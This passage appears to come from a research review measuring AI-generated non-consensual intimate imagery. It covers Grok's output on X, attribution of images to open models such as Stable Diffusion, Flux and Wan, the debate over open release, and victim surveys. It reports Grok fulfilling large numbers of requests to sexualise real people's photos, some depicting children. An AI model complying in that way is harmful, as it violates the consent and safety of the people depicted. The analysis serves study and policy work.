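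The share was fairly steady over the five weeks, staying in the low single digits on most days and peaking slightly above 6%. As on 4chan, a few people had a large effect. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone who requested an image, and nine of those users accounted for 309 cases. Without those nine, the overall share would have been about 2.4%.

The study's data can't show how many such images Grok made, because the researchers don't know what fraction of all conversations they captured. The number depends heavily on Grok's total output. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before its use surged at the end of December, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). If 3% of the images were abusive, Grok would have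 posted about 1,000 abusive images a day in the first period and nearly 15,000 a day in the second.

### Three million images in eleven days

The most quoted figure about Grok comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which estimated that Grok posted 3 million sexualised images over 11 days from 29 December 2025, or 190 a minute. The Center, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the 20,000 (65%) as sexualised, and applying that share to the full number of images gives 3,002,712.

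The sampling is sound, since with 20,000 random images, chance alone would move the estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. Chance matters more for the Center's estimate that about 23,000 of the images showed children, which is scaled up from 101 images in the sample. That number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 due to chance alone, not counting any mistakes in judging age.

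The Center's definition is much broader than Fontana and colleagues'. According to Conger and colleagues, the Center counted an image if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. These criteria concern only the picture's appearance, so an invented woman in a swimsuit would qualify, as would a user's own swimsuit photograph with a new background. The 3 million is therefore a count of sexualised pictures, and the number that showed real people without their consent must be smaller. That number was still very probably large, because many users were openly asking Grok to undress women in other people's photographs.

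Two other groups analysed Grok's images from the same weeks. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed*, a report by the European non-profit AI Forensics, looked for people in "minimal attire".

| Source | Period | Examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
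| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 images | Sexualised people of any age or sex | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised women | 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | Explicit requests for synthetic intimate imagery that Grok fulfilled | 2.94% to 3.05% |

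The three winter estimates are closer than they look. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Applying that share to the sample's 53% figure for minimal attire gives 43%, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. Most of the remaining differences come from whether the estimates include men and children and how they define too little clothing. An estimate of 85% by the researcher Genevieve Oh, which TechSpot reported in January, is well above this range.

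At the low end, Indicator reported a "conservative" estimate by the detection company Copyleaks of roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. The Center's rate is 190 times higher. Both figures can be correct, because Copyleaks counted only the images in the stream it observed that it judged non-consensual, while the Center scaled its result up to everything Grok had posted.

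The Center's count of 3 million and Fontana and colleagues' 3% can't show how far the problem had shrunk by March, because only the count depends on how much people use the service. If use of Grok had doubled while the share stayed at 3%, the number of victims' pictures could have doubled as well. The Center's share of 65% is easier to compare with the 3%, but the two studies measured different things. One classified single images by how they looked, and the other classified whole conversations by what the user had asked for and whether Grok had complied. Fontana and colleagues also collected all their data after X had restricted the feature, and they say they can't tell whether the share rose or fell. Some of the fall is surely real, since by late January Grok was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis. Measuring it would require applying one definition to random samples from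 both periods.

Conger and colleagues also compared Grok's output with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepfakes and concluded that a few days on X had surpassed collections elsewhere. This is clearly true of the number of items, but the MrDeepfakes videos were explicit and had been made over several years, while many of the pictures on X were single edits that put someone in swimwear. The comparison does support the narrower claim that Grok's speed and public setting were new.

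All these studies cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. The January restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, cites a June report that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Those uses include fiction and invented characters, so the figure does not measure synthetic intimate imagery, but it suggests that the public posts were a small part of the sexual material people made with Grok.

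## Attribution and marginal harm: what open models are responsible for

Open models' responsibility for abuse can be defined in two ways. The first is the share of synthetic intimate imagery that people made with them. Estimating this share requires attribution, which means identifying the model that produced each image. The second is marginal harm, the harm that would not have happened if open models had been unavailable. No detector can measure marginal harm, because it depends on what the same people would have done without open models.

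Suppose people make 100 abusive images in a week, 60 of them with open models. If the people who made those 60 would have given up without an open model, the marginal harm is 60 images. If they would have made 45 of the 60 anyway, with a closed chatbot or an old face-swap program, the marginal harm is 15. The share attributed to open models is 60% in both cases. The count of 15 also ignores differences in quality, and the 45 substitutes might have been less convincing.

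### Which models made the images on one board

The most direct attribution evidence comes from the 4chan request board that Cui and colleagues studied in early 2026. They identified AI images with Hive, a commercial detector that also ranks the models that might have made an image and gives each model a confidence score. They attributed every fully generated image to the top-ranked model. For videos, they ran Hive on five random frames and took the majority result.

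Stable Diffusion and its 2023 successor, SDXL, accounted for 42.4% of the 13,539 fully generated images, and Flux for 15.3%. Among the 8,203 videos, Wan accounted for 66.5% and Hunyuan for 7.3%. Developers have released open models in all of these families, so these figures suggest that open models made at least 57.7% of the images and 73.8% of the videos.

The image percentages exclude 2,363 pictures that the researchers classed as undress edits, in which AI had altered only part of a real photograph. Hive often labels such pictures as real, so it cannot reliably identify the model used to make them. Percentages of all AI images on the board should include these pictures in the total, with their model counted as unknown.

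| Images counted | Stable Diffusion family | Flux | All other labels | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated only (13,539) | 42.4% | 15.3% | 42.3% | Left out |
| Fully generated and undress edits (15,902) | 36.1% | 13.0% | 36.0% | 14.9% |

The Stable Diffusion family's share of all the images could be from 36% (if it was used for none of the undress edits) to 51% (if it was used for all of them). Including Flux raises the range to 49% to 64%.

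That range assumes Hive's labels are right, and Cui and colleagues report no test of how often it names the correct model. They chose it for its ability to tell AI images from real ones, which is an easier task. Their rule also gives a picture with a confident label the same weight as one for which the top candidate barely beat the next. The effect of mistakes depends on two error rates:

observed share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-label rate

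If Hive correctly identified 80% of Stable Diffusion images and mislabelled 10% of other images as Stable Diffusion, an observed share of 42.4% would mean a true share of 46%. If it identified 95% but mislabelled 20% of the others, the true share would be 30%. Without the error rates, nobody can tell whether the published figure is too high or too low.

Some evidence suggests that the labels are informative. SDXL accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others, which is plausible because people have published many SDXL adapters of celebrities and very few of private individuals. Purely random labels would not produce that difference. Cui and colleagues also collected 4,216 model variants that users of the board had shared, and found that SDXL (35.9%) and Flux (29.5%) were the most common base models. They take this as confirmation of the image results, but it is only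 partial, since Flux's share of the variants is almost twice its share of the images. People may download Flux variants and rarely use them, or Hive may fail to identify some Flux images.

Even correctly identifying the model family does not establish that the model was open. Black Forest Labs and Alibaba sell some versions of Flux and Wan only as online services, and Cui and colleagues quote service prices for Wan 2.7 when they compare the cost of videos and images. A website can also run an open model for its customers, so the label "Wan" does not show whether someone made a video at home or paid a company to make it.

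The choice of forum probably matters more than any of this, because 4chan attracts people who run models themselves. Seventeen of the 61 most active named accounts on the request board gave others practical advice, including advice on hardware, which is of little use to someone who relies on a website. Medeiros and colleagues studied a different 4chan board and counted 1,049 mentions of the most popular model variant for this purpose, compared with 18 in six Reddit communities. Their 4chan dataset was larger, but the variant still came up about 16 times as often per comment on 4chan. On Reddit, people were more likely to promote commercial nudify services. Cui and colleagues also began collecting in late January, after X had restricted Grok.

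Open-model families therefore probably generated about half or more of the AI images on this board, and a clear majority of the videos. Those shares are not a reliable estimate for synthetic intimate imagery in general, because a teenager who uses a phone app to make a fake nude of a classmate has little reason to post it on 4chan and could easily be using a different model.

### The models behind nudify services

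The largest gap in the attribution evidence concerns the commercial trade. *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, part of a 2024 report by the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes nudify apps as applications built from open models. It also states that open models generate most synthetic intimate imagery and AI-made child abuse material, but gives no percentage for either claim.

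Kamachee and colleagues report that the analysis firm Graphika found 34 providers of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Graphika also found that spam containing referral links to such services had grown by more than 2,000% since January. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) credit Graphika with showing that open models drove this growth, but point out that the firm did not compare open models with closed ones or with older tools such as Photoshop. The visitor numbers also don't identify the model behind any particular site.

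A service has good commercial reasons to choose an open model. The operator of a closed model could notice thousands of undressing requests from one customer and close the account, but nobody can withdraw an open model from a business that already has a copy. Not every service chooses an open model, though. The chat app that the Tech Transparency Project caught producing topless images in April 2026 was using Grok.

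Researchers could test this directly by running an attribution tool on pictures that the services produce from photographs of invented people. But many of those pictures would be undress edits, and Cui and colleagues found attribution unreliable for that kind of edit. Seized servers or payment records would be better evidence. Until someone obtains them, it is reasonable to believe that open models power much of this trade, but not to estimate the exact share.

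### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues developed the standard way of asking what open models add. Their framework has six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They applied it to sexual images that someone has digitally altered without consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals, or groups organised on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, make sexual images of public figures and of people they know.
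2. **Describe the risk that exists without open models.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and later face-swap programs. One Telegram bot had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Software for altering images was already widespread and ran on ordinary computers, so restricting it was unlikely to work. Social media platforms could limit the spread of images, and a non-profit, StopNCII, coordinated their removal.
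4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** People can adapt open models to depict a specific person, after which non-experts can use the result far more easily than Photoshop. Developers of closed models can enforce limits that users of open models can avoid. Several real incidents had already caused clear harm.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk.** Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Acting against variants made for this purpose, and against the images themselves, is feasible.
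6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** People will go on misusing the models that are already out even if future ones have strong safeguards, and they can move to small or encrypted platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for this kind of abuse, but found the added risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. The conclusion about abuse runs against the interests of several of the 25 authors, who worked at organisations that release or host open models, among them Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

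The framework helps locate disagreements but does not produce an estimate. Under the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues write that people had used open models to make "vast amounts" of this imagery, citing incidents rather than a count. They also assessed seven earlier studies against the same six steps and found that only one addressed them all. For example, the Graphika report did not examine existing defences or discuss its own uncertainties.

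The answer also depends on the comparison. NTIA's *An Approach to Analysis of Marginal Risks and Benefits* defines marginal risk as the risk that open weights add beyond closed models or beyond other technologies generally. Open models add a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop or with a closed model that has strict filters. But the Grok episode showed that closed models can be far less strict than DALL-E 2 was, and open models add less risk if the people who now use them could simply switch to a permissive chatbot.

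A third comparison is more useful to a company deciding whether to publish a new model today. It compares the world after the release with a world without the new model, where people already have Stable Diffusion, Flux and Wan on their computers. Open models as a whole could cause very large harm while the next one adds almost none. But the next one could add a lot if it is much better at something that abusers want.

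### The argument for responsibility and its weak points

Kamachee and colleagues make the fullest case against careless open release. They argue that developers who train on sexual images, omit lasting safeguards and publish the weights "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced. The argument rests on several premises, some much stronger than others.

The argument about marginal harm starts from the claim that the image generators of 2022 made abuse much easier than Photoshop and earlier AI tools had. The face-swapping community MrDeepfakes and the Telegram bot are counterexamples because both came first, and the bot also weakens the claim that earlier abuse always took skill. But a face swap needs an existing picture or video, whereas a diffusion model can place a person in any scene the user describes. The premise is therefore convincing for variety, realism and video, but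 weaker for simple undressing, which people could already do with an app in 2019.

Some of those earlier tools were free to download. Kamachee and colleagues say that open software from online communities partly drove the growth in abuse after 2017. Kapoor and colleagues treat that software as part of the pre-existing risk. Anyone who counts it as part of the open ecosystem instead will attribute more harm to openness.

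The argument also depends on open models, rather than AI image generators in general, having caused most of the increase. The contrast between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion supports this, but two well-known cases count against it. NTIA notes that the synthetic images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model, and Grok is also closed.

After people began using Grok's image editor for abuse on a huge scale, with a flood of undressing requests on X, Kamachee and colleagues added a note to their study that closed models can also face severe misuse when their controls are too weak. Weeks earlier, in November 2025, they had examined Grok's video generator, and the results seemed to show that a closed model attracts less misuse even when its owner permits sexual content. The generator accounted for 12.7% of the discussion of video models they found in sexual communities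 on Reddit, but that was only 0.58 times its share in ordinary communities, compared with 1.39 times for Wan.

The best remaining reply is that a company can fix a closed model. X restricted Grok's public replies in January, while Stability AI could do nothing about copies of Stable Diffusion that people had downloaded in 2022. This is a real advantage, but it reduces harm only when the company chooses to act, and X acted after Grok had posted millions of images.

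Most abusers probably use an app or a website rather than downloading a model themselves. If those services secretly run open models, the harm is still attributable to open models. The marginal harm may be smaller, though, because an operator who lost access to open models could look for an alternative. The service would need a closed provider willing to tolerate it, or enough money and skill to train its own model. Some services would surely manage this, while others would close, or charge more and produce worse pictures. I would expect the effect to be substantial, but no study has measured it.

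The last premise is that developers' decisions still make a difference. Stable Diffusion offers a useful comparison because Stability AI openly released several generations and changed its approach to training data between them. The 1.x models of 2022 were trained on a great deal of pornography. For version 2.0, released that November, the company filtered out adult images. Kamachee and colleagues believe it resumed training on them for SDXL in July 2023, although the company's technical report gives no details. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each generation on Civitai.

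| Generation | Variants tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other variants |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The 1.x models have about 200 times as many sexual variants as the 2.x models, mostly because version 2 was unpopular for everything. Based on the ratios, there are roughly 75,700 non-sexual variants of 1.x and 930 of 2.x, an 81-fold difference. The remaining factor of about two and a half is specific to sexual content. Filtering may also have caused some of the general unpopularity, since users complained that version 2 was poor at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. These counts cover all sexual content, including pictures of invented people.

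The comparison is evidence that training data affects what people do with an open model. It is much weaker evidence that the filtering reduced abuse, because users who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1. Alibaba was the only one of ten developers of open video models whose technical report mentioned filtering sexual images from the training data, yet its Wan models became the most popular for sexual video.

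Users could stay with version 1, which illustrates what Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that restraint by the next developer achieves nothing because nobody can recall released weights. Copies of smaller files also persist. Cui and colleagues found that 4chan users shared nearly all of their openly sexual variants through one archive. Of the variants shared there, 63% had at some point disappeared from their original host, but people could still download them.

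Kamachee and colleagues reply that obstacles can reduce harm without stopping everyone, especially since many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research on piracy, in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The analogy is loose, because someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy a legal copy, while synthetic intimate imagery has no legal substitute. Their general point is still sound, because a file that exists somewhere is not equally easy for everyone to find and use.

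The attribution results suggest that the argument about recall is stronger for still images than for video. SDXL was two and a half years old when Cui and colleagues collected their data, and its family still led Flux by a wide margin. Many people making still images were evidently satisfied with old models, so withholding a new one would probably have changed little. Wan appeared only in 2025, yet it accounted for two thirds of the videos by early 2026. If Alibaba had kept it closed, some makers would have used Hunyuan, but the speed of the switch suggests that Wan offered something they wanted and didn't already have.

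### What the release of Flux can show

If open models cause abuse, a major release should produce a detectable change in the data. Hawkins and colleagues found that the number of models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai jumped substantially in August 2024, the month Flux was released. They call the release a "seminal moment" that made it easier to generate pictures of real people.

The timing fits, and the mechanism is plausible because Flux produced better images than earlier open models and people could adapt it at low cost. Hawkins and colleagues identified 1,085 Flux adapters of real people on Civitai after only about five months, compared with 799 for Stable Diffusion. Downloads were similar, at 721,705 and 759,049, even though Stable Diffusion had been available two years longer. However, they found these adapters by searching for "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in their names. If uploaders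 were more likely to put the name of a fashionable new model in a title, the search would exaggerate Flux's lead.

Several other things could have produced some or all of the jump:

- Civitai was growing, so uploads of every kind may have risen at the same time.
- Enthusiasts may have remade adapters of the same celebrities for the new model. That would increase the number of files without adding a single new person.
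- Civitai banned paid requests for models of real people in the same month, which may have changed where and how people shared them.

Comparing "Celebrity" uploads with all other uploads over time would help to separate these explanations. If "Celebrity" uploads rose by 60% in the months after August and all other uploads rose by 50%, for instance, most of the increase would reflect growth in the site as a whole. Flux presumably encouraged people to make adapters of landscapes and cartoon characters too, so the comparison could show that Flux shifted activity towards real people, but not how much activity it created. Hawkins and colleagues do not report uploads over time for the whole site, and their data end after December.

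The rising share of Flux adapters that depicted real people doesn't show whether people would have made the same adapters with SDXL. The data also measure the supply of tools rather than the number of abusive images made with them. Flux had a large effect on uploads, but it did not dominate output on the board that Cui and colleagues studied about 18 months later, where it accounted for 15.3% of the fully generated images.

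The Flux data are good evidence that hobbyists adopt a better open model within weeks and quickly use it to copy real people's likenesses, but weak evidence of how much additional synthetic intimate imagery the release caused. The evidence would be stronger if each of several successive releases were followed by a rise in the number of such images, with no similar rise in a suitable comparison group.

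### What the evidence implies for open release

Defenders of open release mostly accept that this abuse is a real drawback. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights spread power beyond a few companies, let people use AI on private data without sending it to anyone, and allow outsiders to study how models work. They also warn that developers of open models would find it difficult or impossible to comply with laws that hold them responsible for everything users do later. They would rather act against model variants built for abuse and against the distribution of abusive images. They don't weigh the benefits of openness against the risks in their framework, so finding considerable marginal risk does not by itself justify keeping models closed.

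Kamachee and colleagues, writing almost two years later, do not ask for that either. They say that open models are not necessarily harmful on balance and that powerful ones are probably inevitable. They want developers to filter the training data, build in safeguards that are hard to remove, and test what a model can do after users have trained it further. None of the ten video developers they examined reported doing such tests. The two positions are closer than the public debate suggests, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI co-wrote both papers. The papers differ mainly over whether the original developer should have to act, or only the people and sites further down the chain.

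Child-safety researchers put more weight on the original release. The American non-profit Thorn told NTIA that people were already using open models to turn innocent pictures of children into abuse material, which they used for extortion and bullying. The study that met all six of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, published by David Thiel and colleagues in 2023, found that photorealistic computer-made images were less than 1% of the child abuse material on forums dedicated to it, and that most of the computer-made material came from Stable Diffusion models. The researchers nonetheless worried that computer-made material would become more common, and that investigators would lose time separating invented children from real ones who needed help.

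NTIA (2024) concluded that open models increase the risk of both synthetic intimate imagery and child abuse material beyond that from closed models and older technology, because of the volume and speed they allow. It still recommended that the government monitor open models rather than mandate restrictions on them. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's explanation that it preferred to collect better evidence first because measuring marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult".

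That recommendation covered AI in general, and NTIA had to weigh harms as different as disinformation and sexual abuse. The evidence for added harm was already much stronger for sexual abuse than for disinformation, where NTIA called the assessments mixed. A single policy for all open models was therefore a poor fit for this problem. The definition of the models that the White House had asked NTIA to study was also a poor fit, because it depended partly on size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only 860 million parameters, and NTIA noted that no open image generator at the time had more than 10 billion. A restriction aimed at the largest models would have missed the ones that people were using to make this imagery.

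## Victimisation: how many people are depicted, and who they are

Converting a count of images into a count of victims requires knowing how often each person appears. Han and colleagues found 3,803 named people in the roughly 43,000 videos on MrDeepfakes. The ten most targeted celebrities appeared in 400 to 900 videos each, while over 40% of the named people appeared in only one.

"The number of victims" can mean everyone depicted, only those who know they have been depicted, or only those who report it. Suppose someone has made synthetic intimate imagery of 1,000 people in a city, 100 of them find out, and 40 of those tell the police, a hotline or a website. A perfect survey of the whole city would find 100 victims and records of those reports would show 40, so both would miss the 900 people who never found out.

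People are probably less likely to know about a synthetic image of themselves than a real one, because a stranger can make it from a holiday picture without their knowledge, whereas someone who sent a partner a nude photograph knows it exists. People who aren't famous are especially unlikely to find out. On the 4chan request board, Cui and colleagues found imagery of one celebrity in 38 different threads, while imagery of people who weren't famous rarely left the thread where it first appeared. Grok's public replies on X are an exception, because the altered picture can appear under the victim's own post.

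### Adults in ten countries

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the most detailed survey of adults. In mid-2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea and six European countries, with quotas for age, gender and region in each country. YouGov asked them whether, since they turned 18, anyone had created an image of them without permission in which their face or body was "digitally altered" to show them in a nude or sexual way. Across the ten countries, 8.0% said yes (95% confidence interval 7.3% to 8.7%).

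That figure is a poor estimate of how many people AI had affected. The question covers images edited in Photoshop and even crude jokes made with a phone app, and an older respondent could be remembering something from decades ago. The combined figure also weights each country by population, so the United States and Mexico dominate it.

Umbach and colleagues also cite an earlier paper, led by Umbach, with survey questions specifically about sexual or nude deepfakes. Only 1.2% of respondents reported being depicted in one. According to Indicator, that paper also used a mid-2023 survey in ten countries, so both figures probably come from the same people. If so, the nearly sevenfold difference is due to the questions. The 1.2% is the better baseline for synthetic intimate imagery, although some victims would not have known what software the maker used.

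Small percentages in surveys are also sensitive to false answers. Here, 1.2% is about 200 people. If 0.5% of all respondents wrongly answered yes, by mistake or as a joke, about 80 of those 200 would not be victims. YouGov's checks for bots and rushed responses should have removed some of these answers, but not all. The figure can therefore be too high because of false answers and too low because some victims don't know they have been depicted, and nobody has measured either error.

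Both figures are also old. YouGov asked its questions a year before the release of Flux and more than two years before people began using Grok to undress women on X. Repeating the same question in the same countries would be the simplest way to find out how much victimisation has grown.

The survey is more useful on what victims do once they know about the abuse. Of those who had experienced any of five forms of image-based abuse, 38.8% had reported it to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine. Another 14.3% had told only friends, family or someone else they knew, 30.9% had told nobody, and the rest did not answer. Respondents answered about their most significant experience, which often involved a real photograph, so the reporting rate for synthetic images could be quite different. It could be lower if victims expect the police to dismiss a fake, or higher if they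 feel less embarrassed about a picture they never posed for.

### Children and schools

The largest estimate for children comes from UNICEF's February statement *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), which reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. UNICEF carried out the research with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation. Interviewers questioned one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or caregiver per household, using nationally representative samples.

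UNICEF writes that 1.2 million children "disclosed" this, but the number is an estimate scaled up from the children sampled. In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25. If that was the highest national rate, the average across the 11 countries was lower. The announcement doesn't give the other countries' rates or the wording of the question. The wording matters because a child could reasonably answer yes about a classmate's crude collage if asked only about a fake picture, but no if asked about one made with AI.

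Even with those doubts, 4% of children in a single year is much higher than 1.2% of adults over their adult lives. The countries, ages and questions differ, so the ratio between the two figures means little. Part of the difference is probably real, since digitally undressing someone in a photograph had become much easier by 2025 and teenagers often share pictures of themselves. The 4% may also be an undercount, because some children may have hidden the abuse from the interviewer, particularly with a parent taking part in the same study, and others would not have known about it.

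UNICEF also found that up to two thirds of children in some of the countries worry that someone could use AI to make fake sexual images or videos. This shows how widely children know about the technology, but it doesn't measure how many have been victims.

Surveys in schools often ask whether students have heard of a case, which produces much higher numbers than asking whether they have been depicted. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of American high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. This is not a victimisation rate, because in a school of 1,000 students the result would be 15% whether 150 students had heard about a picture of one girl or about pictures of ten.

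Asking students whether they have heard of a case can reveal cases that asking them about themselves would miss, because classmates may see a picture before the girl in it does. But students can also repeat false rumours, and many can describe the same case. A researcher could correct for the double counting by asking how many victims each student knew of and who they were, but students would then have to identify victims to a stranger.

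Hawkins and colleagues also cite a British finding that 13% of teenagers had "experienced" a sexually explicit deepfake. "Experienced" could include receiving a fake picture of a celebrity in a group chat, so the figure is not a victimisation rate either.

Known school cases are far fewer than any of these surveys suggest. Medeiros and colleagues cite a count of nearly 90 schools in 28 countries where students have used AI tools to make sexual images of classmates since 2023. The count includes at least 600 victims, more than 60 of them in one North American case. UNICEF's estimate of the number of victims in 11 countries in one year is 2,000 times as large. The two figures cover different countries and kinds of incident, but most of the gap must come from cases that never became public.

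Forum data are a poor substitute for surveying children. Medeiros and colleagues flagged 4,153 comments, or 1.5% of their 4chan collection, for references to minors. Most of these described adult public figures as though they were underage, or concerned people who had just turned 18 or were about to, so the figure is not a count of children. The researchers reported the threads to the organisation that partners with American authorities on such cases.

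### Women and men

In studies of the imagery and the tools, nearly all the targets are women. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often on MrDeepfakes, 95.3% were women. The share was about the same among the model variants that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand. Of 864 openly sexual adapters of particular people that Cui and colleagues found on the 4chan request board, 98.6% depicted female celebrities. The share of women was somewhat lower, at about 90%, in the paid requests for real people that Ghosh and colleagues found on Civitai.

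In the adult survey's 2023 data, by contrast, a higher share of men (9.4%) than women (6.6%) said someone had made a digitally altered nude or sexual image of them. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

One explanation is that the two kinds of study cover different behaviour. People visit a forum for this imagery to find sexual pictures, and most want pictures of women. A man whose friends pasted his face onto a naked body as a joke in a group chat would answer yes in a survey, but his picture would probably never reach the forum. The survey also found that men were more likely than women to describe their experience of image-based abuse as funny or flattering. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the result also covers real images.

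Women may also be less likely to know they have been depicted, in which case a survey would miss more female victims than male ones. A joke among friends works only if the man sees it, whereas someone who makes sexual pictures of a colleague for his own use has reason to hide them. Careless answers would narrow the difference between the sexes if men and women gave them equally often, or create one if young men gave more of them. The survey is good evidence that men are victims more often than the forums suggest, but weak evidence that they are victims more often than women.

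Grok's output falls between the two. Fontana and colleagues found that 80.9% of the people in the conversations they confirmed as abusive looked feminine and 19.1% masculine. Their AI model matched human judgments on this in 99.5% of a sample of 200. The share of men may be larger because people use X for political argument as well as sexual content. Donald Trump was the third most frequently identified target, in 20 conversations, and Elon Musk was also near the top. Many of those edits were presumably meant to ridicule them.

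Politicians make up only 2.2% of the most-depicted people on MrDeepfakes and 5.3% of the targets on Grok, but the risk for women in politics is substantial. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, which found tens of thousands of items on 11 websites depicting 26 members of the U.S. Congress, 25 of them women. Women hold a little over a quarter of the seats, so roughly one in six of the women in Congress were depicted, compared with almost none of the men.

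### Celebrities and private people

Cui and colleagues report that 55.8% of the synthetic intimate imagery on the 4chan request board depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. If both figures were right and comparable, the typical victim would have changed from a celebrity to a non-celebrity within a few years.

The 4.7% baseline is doubtful. Cui and colleagues do not say which study it comes from. On MrDeepfakes, the site they most often use for comparison, 95.3% of the most-depicted people were women, which leaves exactly 4.7% who were not. The baseline may be a misreading of a figure about the sex of the people depicted. Han and colleagues actually found that 271 of the 1,942 people, or 14%, fell far below the site's own minimum for a celebrity.

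The available figures on private people use different units and definitions:

| Source | Place and period | What it counted | Who counted as private | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | MrDeepfakes, late 2023 | 1,942 most-depicted people | People far below 100,000 followers (200,000 on TikTok) | 14% |
| Medeiros and colleagues | One 4chan board, June to November 2025 | 6,288 requests labelled by type of target | People the text suggested the requester knew offline | 3% |
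| Cui and colleagues | Another 4chan board, January to March 2026 | 24,105 images and videos | People an AI classifier did not identify as celebrities | 56% |
| Cui and colleagues | The same board and period | 16,876 requests | People not identified as celebrities by name or photograph | 75% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Grok on X, February to March 2026 | 1,822 appearances of a target | People an AI model labelled as private individuals | 23% |

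MrDeepfakes officially allowed only celebrities, so its 14% consists of people who appeared there despite the rules. They include 29 people for whom the researchers could find no online presence, and 38 Guatemalan newscasters whom two users had put into more than 300 videos. The figure may be too low, because Han and colleagues examined only the most frequently depicted half of the people, and those in a single video are more likely to be obscure. It could also be too high, because some victims may have deleted their accounts after the abuse and so looked less famous than they had been. Since the site banned private people, their low share there is very weak evidence of how common such victims were elsewhere.

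The request board had no such restriction. Some people who made images there refused to depict celebrities, and some asked requesters for the woman's name and how they knew her. Of the ten most active named makers, six had started at least one thread with restrictions on whom they would depict. A few makers' preferences can therefore shift the mix of victims on a board toward celebrities or away from them.

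The 55.8% also depends on the classifier's accuracy. The classifier used two passes of Google's Gemini model, the first to recognise a face and the second to check the result against the whole picture. It labelled 88 of 100 test images correctly, but Cui and colleagues do not report which kind of mistake was more common. If half the test images showed celebrities and all 12 mistakes were celebrities it failed to recognise, the true share of private people would be about 42%. Again assuming an even split, the share would be about 73% if all 12 were private people mistaken for celebrities.

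The classifier seems more likely to have mistaken celebrities for private people than the reverse. The instructions for the second pass listed professional lighting and clean backgrounds as signs of a celebrity, and required the model to be very confident before confirming one. It could easily have missed a fake picture of an actress in an ordinary bedroom. It would also have counted any invented women on the board as private people, because it had no category for people who do not exist.

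The requests are better evidence. Many came with an ordinary, unaltered photograph that the requester had chosen, so the person in it almost certainly existed. Three quarters of the requests were for people the classifier did not identify as celebrities. Even if a fair number of those people were minor influencers, a large majority of requesters on this board probably wanted pictures of people who were not well known.

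Private people probably make up a larger share of the victims than of the images. The board's celebrity imagery depicted 2,700 people, with an average of about four items each, and the top 50 accounted for 38% of it. Cui and colleagues did not count the private people. If each appeared in four items, there would be about 3,400 of them, or 56% of all victims. If each appeared only once, there would be about 13,400, or 83%.

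Medeiros and colleagues' study of another 4chan board seems to contradict this. They found 6,098 requests for celebrities and 190 for private people, and flagged 0.45% of all comments as targeting someone private. Both studies cover the same website, less than a year apart, so the victims are unlikely to have changed that much in between.

The two boards have different cultures. The one that Medeiros and colleagues studied focuses on adapters, and training one takes about 20 photographs, which are easier to find of an actress than of a neighbour. The request board serves people who have one photograph and want someone else to make the image.

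But the method matters at least as much. Medeiros and colleagues worked from text alone, so they could identify a private target only if a comment mentioned it. A photograph posted with the words "her please" would not be enough. They counted 17,702 requests for images, of which at least 11,400 had no identified type of target. The private share could therefore be anywhere from about 1%, if none of those requests were for private people, to about 66%, if all of them were. The upper figure is not far from the request board's 75%.

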